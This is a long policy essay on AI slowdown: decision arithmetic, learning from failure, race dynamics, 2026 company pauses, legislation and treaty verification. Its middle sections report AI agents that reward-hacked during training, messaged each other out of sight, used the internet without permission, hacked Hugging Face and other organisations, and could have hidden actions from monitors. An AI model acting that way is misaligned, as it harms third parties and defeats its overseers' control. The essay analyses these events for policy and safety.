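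In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. 64% wanted developers to wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or never to build it, and 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for that kind of halt, and "until proven safe" is an easy phrase to agree with. A question that also mentioned delayed cures or competition with China might have got a different answer. Still, the gap is large enough that better wording probably wouldn't produce a majority for fast, unregulated development.

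Politicians as different as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon have noticed, and Rodriguez counts both, along with Bill Gates and the pope, among those who want tighter limits. Public opinion matters for consent, and on these figures the strong public buy-in that the *Statement on Superintelligence* sets as its second condition is a long way off. But it isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is, since most voters know less about AI than the surveyed researchers do.

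### How 5% and 95% can lead to the same vote

A person who puts the risk at 5% and one who puts it at 95% may both vote for delay, and a simple calculation shows why. Treat a catastrophe as worth nothing. Let *p* be the risk of going ahead today, *d* the share of the benefits that a year's delay loses, and *r* the share of the risk that a year's research removes. Waiting a year is better if

(1 − (1 − *r*)*p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − *p*,

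which means

*r* > *d*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *d*)).

Let *d* be 1%, slightly more than the share of people who die each year. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should then wait a year if that year's research removes at least 19% of the risk, while someone who puts it at 95% should wait if the research removes as little as 0.05% of it.

Someone who expects AI to go well may still support delay. She would have to wait for benefits she expects, and she accepts this only because she thinks researchers will learn enough in the meantime. She may also distrust her own forecast. Someone who doesn't expect the benefits to arrive gives up almost nothing by waiting. He can support delay with hardly any faith in safety research, and many people who share his forecast are in that position.

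They would soon disagree about when to stop waiting. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the first person goes ahead after one year, with the risk at 4%, while the second waits 14 years for it to fall to a similar level. If research removes only a tenth each year, the first goes ahead immediately and the second waits 23 years. If research removes nothing, even the second should go ahead by this calculation, because it counts waiting as a loss and gives no value to never launching. To justify a permanent ban, the second person has to value the world as it is, or the generations who would inherit it, more than a one in twenty chance of something far better.

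## Whether the damage from failures can be contained and repaired

Wildavsky's resilience and Buterin's defensive acceleration both depend on people being able to repair whatever goes wrong with advanced AI. Whether they can depends on the kind of failure. People learn from failures when four conditions hold:

- The damage is bounded, so enough people and institutions survive to repair it.
- Somebody notices the damage.
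- Investigators can trace it to its cause. Otherwise they may fix the wrong thing.
- The damage spreads more slowly than people respond.

### Aircraft and refrigerators

Nielsen gives the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, as an example of successful learning from failure. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, made dozens of changes and resumed flights in March without knowing the cause. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. Engineers then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate thousands of flights. Within three months the cabin split open, showing that repeated pressurising had weakened the metal. Other manufacturers used the finding to build safer jets. The crashes were impossible to miss, and they killed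 no one outside the planes.

Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which aren't poisonous. Nielsen counts this as the market responding well to an immediate danger. But CFCs were also destroying the ozone layer, and buyers couldn't see that damage or connect it to their refrigerators. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted the damage in 1974, and British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, about half a century after the switch. Governments then agreed to phase out CFCs. It helped that Du Pont, the largest manufacturer, had started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and expected to profit from selling them. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover in about 2066.

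The damage to the ozone layer happened slowly enough to be repaired, but people had caused it with CFCs, which they adopted to replace refrigerants they knew were toxic or flammable. AI companies could make the same mistake if they train away the bad behaviour their testers catch and leave the kinds that testers miss.

### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

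Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

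He describes four ways in which a technology could do this, and each one defeats learning differently:

- **Destruction becomes easy.** Bostrom imagines that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A tiny fraction of people would then be enough to destroy cities faster than anyone could rebuild them.
- **Striking first becomes safe.** Frightened governments attack one another although they understand the danger perfectly well. More knowledge doesn't help, because ignorance wasn't the problem.
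- **Small harms add up.** Millions of people each do slight damage, as they do by burning oil, and the total may be hard to reverse by the time it is obvious.
- **The first use goes wrong.** A technology has a hidden flaw that causes disaster before anyone can study it.

Scientists have made errors of the last kind before. In 1954 American physicists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would play no part. Twelve years earlier, physicists on the atomic bomb project had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their successors had to rely on calculations, fortunately correct, showing that it wouldn't.

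AI could plausibly fit all four descriptions. A model might help amateurs make a pathogen, or give one country an advantage so large that its rivals feel they have to attack first. AI might gradually take over people's work and decisions, or the first system strong enough to escape control might escape.

### The danger in the remedy

Bostrom argues that only two changes would protect the world against most black balls: policing good enough to stop almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and global institutions able to make states cooperate. As an illustration, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI programs interpret the recordings, and officials investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that at about $140 per person each year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

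He also explains that people can't safely wait until they need such a system, because it would take many years to build and someone might publish a recipe for mass destruction next week. Even a clear danger doesn't guarantee agreement. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament.

This remedy could do more harm than the disasters it is meant to prevent. Bostrom concedes that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a terrible ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, while an event that killed 15% of humanity probably wouldn't be. Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that the remedy is worth this risk.

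The astronomer Milan Ćirković worries that surveillance would also create more of the people it is meant to catch. He argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of those who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, and the effect would have to be enormous to defeat Bostrom's argument. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, the world has about 8,000 such people. Surveillance that stopped 99.9% of them would leave eight. Even if repression tripled the number of such people, 24 would get through, compared with 8,000 without surveillance.

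But if a single person could kill everyone, eight is too many. The surveillance would have to be almost perfect, which is also what a tyrant would want.

Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance and avoid inventing the catastrophic ones. This would be wonderful if it worked, but it requires foresight that Cowen says nobody has. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns about relying too much on governance.

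Bostrom also suggests cheaper measures that guard particular danger points, such as having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA so that laboratories don't each need their own machine. These measures would stop only some disasters, but they don't require monitoring the whole population. The large data centres used to train frontier AI models are a similar danger point.

### When people are no longer needed

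Societies repair damage through courts, elections and strikes, which work partly because powerful people need everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove that need without a sudden takeover.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because companies need workers and customers and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, pay for work comes to about 60% of national output and consumer spending to about 70%. If AI did most of the work, workers would receive a smaller share of the money and have less to spend. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have little reason to care what its citizens thought. Those companies could also spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and culture, which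 would make it harder for people to vote for something different.

This process might happen without any visible failure. Output could grow quickly and most people could live comfortably while their share of economic power shrank towards zero. In the worst version, AI-run businesses eventually outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is richer than ever. By then, the institutions that might have helped them would have little reason to help.

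Research on oil states partly supports the argument about taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tend to be less democratic, and one of his explanations was that their governments don't have to bargain with taxpayers. But Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it already had strong institutions when it found oil. Retired people in rich democracies also have a lot of political influence, though they do little paid work. So people can keep power after they stop being economically useful, if they secure it beforehand. But this would be harder with advanced AI. Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive one themselves.

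*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is fair, since voters who were losing their jobs might well interrupt that progress while they still had the votes. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would make resistance difficult, because companies and countries that kept humans in charge would lose to those that didn't. They admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They also think making each AI obey its designers wouldn't be enough, since an obedient system can still replace people whose influence came from their work.

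If they are right, people have to rely on anticipation rather than resilience, acting before most of the damage has happened. It is difficult to get a government to do that when the problem looks like prosperity.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of the conditions for learning, because OpenAI and outside researchers documented it in unusual detail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared computer system. In late May a team inside OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. But the managers who dealt with the outage agents caused on 4 July didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI rebuilt the system, closed the gaps it had found and, like the airline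 that resumed Comet flights in March 1954, started testing again before it understood the cause. By 8 July the agents were messaging one another again.

Over the next few days the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face's own security team and AI agents detected and stopped it. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected the alarm to the attack the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard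 that Hugging Face had already done so.

The first note therefore came 68 days before the alarm that led OpenAI to discover the attack. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The damage was limited, and the victim noticed it, but the agents acted much faster than the company running them.

OpenAI did better at tracing the causes. It found that some training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and that the agents rarely gave up. Of the test problems that agents discussed on their message board during the attack, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents already had the answers they needed and kept attacking Hugging Face only because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them, and the attack did not improve their scores.

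OpenAI restricted access to the main model, delayed training runs, isolated its tests more tightly and used more computing power to monitor what its models write as they reason. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and the days after the attack when OpenAI still didn't know what its agents had done. Outsiders therefore have a better account of how the agents behaved than of why the company was slow to notice.

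### Who noticed the other breaches

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a configuration mistake that left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests went back to April, so some of the breaches may have gone undisclosed for three months or more. One of the models published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

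In September, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent had accessed off-limits files on Australia's Medicare statistics website. The files apparently contained no patient records.

India's cyber-security agency, CERT-In, described similar cases on 15 October. Agents belonging to unnamed AI developers had gone beyond their research tasks and read business records, including confidential ones, at Indian organisations. *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that none of the organisations noticed. They found out because the developers reviewed their own records and told them.

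If victims don't notice breaches, the public hears only about those by companies that check what their agents did and choose to report it. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on learning from failure, because a careless developer would appear to have a better safety record than a careful one. But victims do sometimes notice. Spain's data protection agency received its first report of a breach blamed on an AI agent from the organisation that suffered it. The agency cautioned that the report needed further analysis and that one case doesn't establish a trend.

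Criminals are using agents too. Eurasia Review cites the security company GreyNoise, which found in September that attackers using AI had broken into at least 395 organisations in 48 countries through flaws in printing software. At one American high school, an attacker took control of the network seven minutes after getting in. But the attackers did not get that far at most of the organisations, and one organisation's firewall blocked them altogether.

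The incidents have continued. In late October, Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) described a reported intrusion into Anthropic through another company's software. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that in December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent trying to steal its cloud credentials, and that related attacks succeeded at two other companies.

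Sometimes an ordinary check is enough to contain a failure. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an open-source maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into a shared program, rejected malicious code. Software projects reviewed changes this way long before anyone worried about AI agents. The review works because somebody reads a change before accepting it, so it will work less well if AI produces far more code than maintainers have time to read.

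### How long defenders have

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that the length of hacking tasks that AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. On apprentice-level tasks, the models' average success rate had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%. By July 2026, OpenAI was citing the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, complicated attacks. OpenAI also concluded from the Hugging Face incident that these abilities carry over to real systems. But defenders can use AI too, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the attack with open-source models.

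The evidence on biology is more reassuring, though it is getting old. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may have made no difference or even made success slightly less likely.

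Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a modest effect. The trial still suggests that chatbots in mid-2025 couldn't easily replace practical laboratory skill. It doesn't show how much newer models would help, or how much any model would help a trained biologist, who already has the skill the novices lacked.

How much time defenders have to prepare depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can monitor its own model and cut off users who misuse it, but nobody can do that when people run a model on their own computers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a company discovers that its new model is dangerously good at hacking and gives it to defenders first, they have roughly four months before attackers can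 download a similar model.

Four months isn't long by past standards. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious software flaws that attackers were known to be using. If they kept fixing half of what remained every 55 days, the share still open after 120 days would be

0.5^(120/55) ≈ 22%.

AI could write software fixes faster, but many hospitals and schools would still be slow to install them because they have old equipment and few technicians. The delays are worse in biology. Even the first Covid vaccines, which were developed unusually fast, took about 11 months to go from the published genetic sequence to authorisation. CEPI, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut that to 100 days. Even if it succeeded, factories would then have to make billions of doses.

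### Failures with no survivors

The record of AI incidents, like that of earlier inventions, contains only failures that people survived. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people need to live through three serious failures before they learn how to prevent an unsurvivable one. If 1% of serious failures are unsurvivable, the chance of surviving all three is 0.99³, or about 97%. If 10% are, the chance is about 73%, and if half are, it is 12.5%. The unsurvivable share could also rise as systems become more capable, in which case surviving early failures would be little evidence that people would survive later ones.

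Supporters of going ahead can answer that people can learn from smaller failures before a disaster happens. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and airlines have learned a great deal from near misses. Researchers can learn from the attack on Hugging Face in the same way. The agents ignored the limits of their task, cooperated without permission and continued when they should have given up. All of these behaviours could contribute to an AI takeover, and researchers can now look for them and try to train them away.

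People can learn about a disaster from near misses only if the disaster would begin in a similar way. The patient, deceptive system that Yudkowsky and Soares fear wouldn't produce any near misses. The July agents were easy to study because they wrote down much of what they were planning, in their reasoning and on a message board that investigators could read afterwards. If a more capable system planned in a form that people couldn't read, people would have to detect the attack from its effects, as Hugging Face did, and do so before those effects became too large to reverse.

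## Whether companies and governments could hold to a slowdown

People have more reason to slow down if they can't count on repairing the damage from a failure. But many executives and researchers say they want a slower pace and can't slow down alone. Whether they are right depends on what a developer gains by racing, how dangerous it thinks the race is, and how well it can see what its rivals are doing.

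### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to race or to pace. If they choose the same, they share the benefits of advanced AI and get 60 each. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. Each developer that races also adds a separate chance *q* of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and pacing adds none. The numbers are invented. The table gives A's average result.

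| What they do | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only A races | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| Only B races | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| Both race | 48.6 | 15 | 2.4 |

When *q* is 10%, A does better by racing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 48.6, although each would have got 60 if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

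When *q* is 50%, A does best by copying B. If B paces, A gets 60 by pacing and only 50 by racing, because winning would kill it half the time. If B races, A gets 15 by racing and 10 by pacing. This is an assurance game, in which each player will hold back if it is confident that the other will. When *q* is 80%, A should pace even if B races, since a second racer mostly adds to the danger. With these payoffs, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once *q* reaches 40%, and once *q* reaches 67%, pacing is the best choice whatever the other player does.

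Two developers who both think winning would probably kill them have no selfish reason to race against a rival that holds back. But each still needs some confidence that the other will hold back. A developer that puts the risk of death from winning at 50% should hold back if it sees at least a one in three chance that its rival will. If it puts the risk at 42%, it needs to be about 81% sure.

One optimist is enough to prevent a slowdown. If B thinks *q* is 10%, it will race. A may think *q* is 50%, but if it knows what B thinks, it will race too, because racing gives it 15 and holding back gives it 10. Some people who worry about AI give roughly this reason for working at AI companies. The loser's payoff also matters. Someone who thinks living under a rival's superintelligence would be as bad as dying should set that payoff at zero, and will then race if the rival does, however dangerous the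 race is.

Mutual monitoring helps even when both developers are optimists. Suppose both put *q* at 10% and agree to pace, but will both race if either catches the other cheating. A developer that cheats gets 90 if the other doesn't notice and 48.6 if the other notices in time. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 72%. If both put *q* at 1%, that chance has to exceed 97%, so more optimistic developers need more reliable monitoring.

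*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams that can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger generally rises as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because teams that know they are nearly level have the most to gain by cutting corners. Inspectors may therefore do better to report whether a rival is keeping to an agreement than how good its models are.

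### China and the least careful company

Accelerationists argue that if careful developers slow down, China or whichever company cares least about safety will take the lead. In the model, this means B will race whatever A does, so pacing only lowers A's own result from 48.6 to 18. The argument holds if B would in fact race regardless and the danger is moderate.

Careless domestic companies are easier to restrain than foreign ones, because a government can restrict every company in its territory at once. American law can't restrict a Chinese developer, and many people who fear AI also fear that an authoritarian government would use it to dominate everyone else.

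One reply is that America has some time to spare. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If the leader slows to a fraction *f* of its old pace and the follower doesn't slow at all, a lead of *L* months lasts

*L* ÷ (1 − *f*)

months. Halving the pace would use up a seven-month lead in 14 months, while slowing by a tenth would take almost six years to do so. The lead might last longer than that, because followers learn partly from the leader. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. A slower leader gives them less to copy. But a lead can be spent only once, and a country that spends it now won't have it when its systems are more dangerous.

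Another reply is that China's leaders want to survive too. If they share Grace's view that everyone might lose this race, they are in the assurance game and have reason to accept a mutual slowdown. This is plausible, but public statements are weak evidence of it, because a country that is behind benefits from slowing the one ahead whether or not its leaders fear the technology.

The United States could also slow China without its consent by restricting its access to AI chips. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and a Taiwanese company makes most of them, using machines that only one Dutch company sells. Yet in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and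 AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

Supporters say these sales keep China dependent on American technology. Even if they do, a government can't easily argue that China leaves it no time to slow down while approving the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to Chinese companies. House leaders of both parties now want chip restrictions in the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

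### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone while rivals carried on. This is a strong example for accelerationists, because the company best known for caution had concluded that it couldn't hold to a pause on its own.

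The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both paused some of their work in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, said it had halted outside tests of their hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

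OpenAI's next pause was broader and shorter. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and running them with tools. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company spent the pause having teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

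The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI now bars internet access during training. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

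In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. Before the end of the year, though, Epoch was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on office work.

These pauses show that a company can hold back despite competition. OpenAI stopped valuable work even though no law required it to and no rival had promised to do the same. But it stopped because its own systems were attacking other people's computers, which exposed it to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI decided when to end them. Nobody has yet seen a leading company hold back for six months while a competitor overtakes it.

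### Letting outsiders in

In September Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could then tell each of the racing companies whether the others are keeping their word.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company has begun giving a METR team this access and that METR will publish its results. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

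The companies disagreed with evaluators about who would control the reports. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to sources cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic says this isn't true of all its talks. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but doesn't ask to approve the full text.

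In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four groups. Apollo Research, for example, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether its models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

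Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and that each group has different access. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the announcement itself concedes that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners, since nobody forced OpenAI to do this. His conclusion that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge seems right. Anthropic has so far kept more of its promise than OpenAI has.

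The OpenAI pilots examine whether models misbehave and whether monitors notice, so a rival couldn't use them to check whether OpenAI was holding to a slowdown. METR's October report on Anthropic comes closer to allowing that kind of check, but a rival would probably want to see the redacted evidence before slowing down itself.

### What the American government did

President Trump has opposed a slowdown, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he signed the White House accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards. None of these promises limits how fast a company may train its next model, and nobody can sue a company for breaking them.

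The administration has since created offices to deal with AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead a Super Intelligence Force, which will consult AI companies, consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure. On 5 November the Justice Department set up a task force to work with him. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as protecting American AI from foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters. This protection could help preserve a lead by making models harder to steal, but it isn't a way to slow development.

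Congress is more willing to consider limits. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September. In November Democrats won both chambers, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Several of the bills under discussion could slow development:

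- The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting it to require audits of recursive self-improvement, and her Republican co-author hasn't accepted the changes.
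- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered in September, would pause advanced development until a new federal department had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Bernie Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades.
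- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to do so after certain disasters.

The Sanders bill shows how hard it is to write such a law. Crowell & Moring says the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission. Today's models can arguably do both, so the bill's scope depends heavily on whether a system must meet every criterion or only some.

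Any of these bills also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats will have 56 of 100 senators and at least 259 of 435 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. They would probably get those votes only for a mild bill, or after a disaster. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* found no consensus in early December on what a final law should contain.

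### Talks with China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

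Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement about nuclear weapons in 2024.

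The Chinese president asked for coordination and the American president refused global rules, which is awkward for the accelerationist argument. Xi may not be sincere, but the United States could test him by proposing a limit with inspections. Neither government has publicly proposed such a limit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that chip controls remain a serious dispute and that the two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

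### How inspectors could check a pause

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It relies on the large number of chips that training requires. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce three main rules:

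1. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of 2023, must keep the chips in a declared building that inspectors monitor.
2. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ are legal, but developers must declare them and accept monitoring.
3. Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

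Inspectors would first trace chips from the few factories that make them and check that each is where its owner says it is. They would then have to find out what the chips were doing, and Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is working on. The developer keeps a log of its training, and inspectors check whether the training described in the log could have produced the saved records. To hide a large run, a developer would have to falsify the log convincingly or use chips that inspectors didn't know about.

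The 16-chip threshold and the limit on training fit together. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so 16 of them would take

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the limit. Inspectors could safely miss a few clusters that small. But a thousand hidden chips would reach it in a month, using about as much electricity as a thousand American homes, and a large factory could conceal that. The biggest AI data centres use hundreds of times more power and would be very hard to hide. It would be much easier to verify a pause on the largest training runs than the limit in this draft, which is about a twentieth of the computing power that Epoch estimates GPT-4 needed.

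Smuggling would make a count of chips less reliable. American officials have investigated Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, over allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres until the Commerce Department addressed this gap in an interim rule on 16 November. An inspector who counted only the chips inside China would have missed the rented ones.

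A limit on training also does not restrict existing models. Companies could still improve them with better tools or run thousands of copies to do AI research, which is one reason to restrict how models are used as well as how they are trained. A government could also run a secret programme, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

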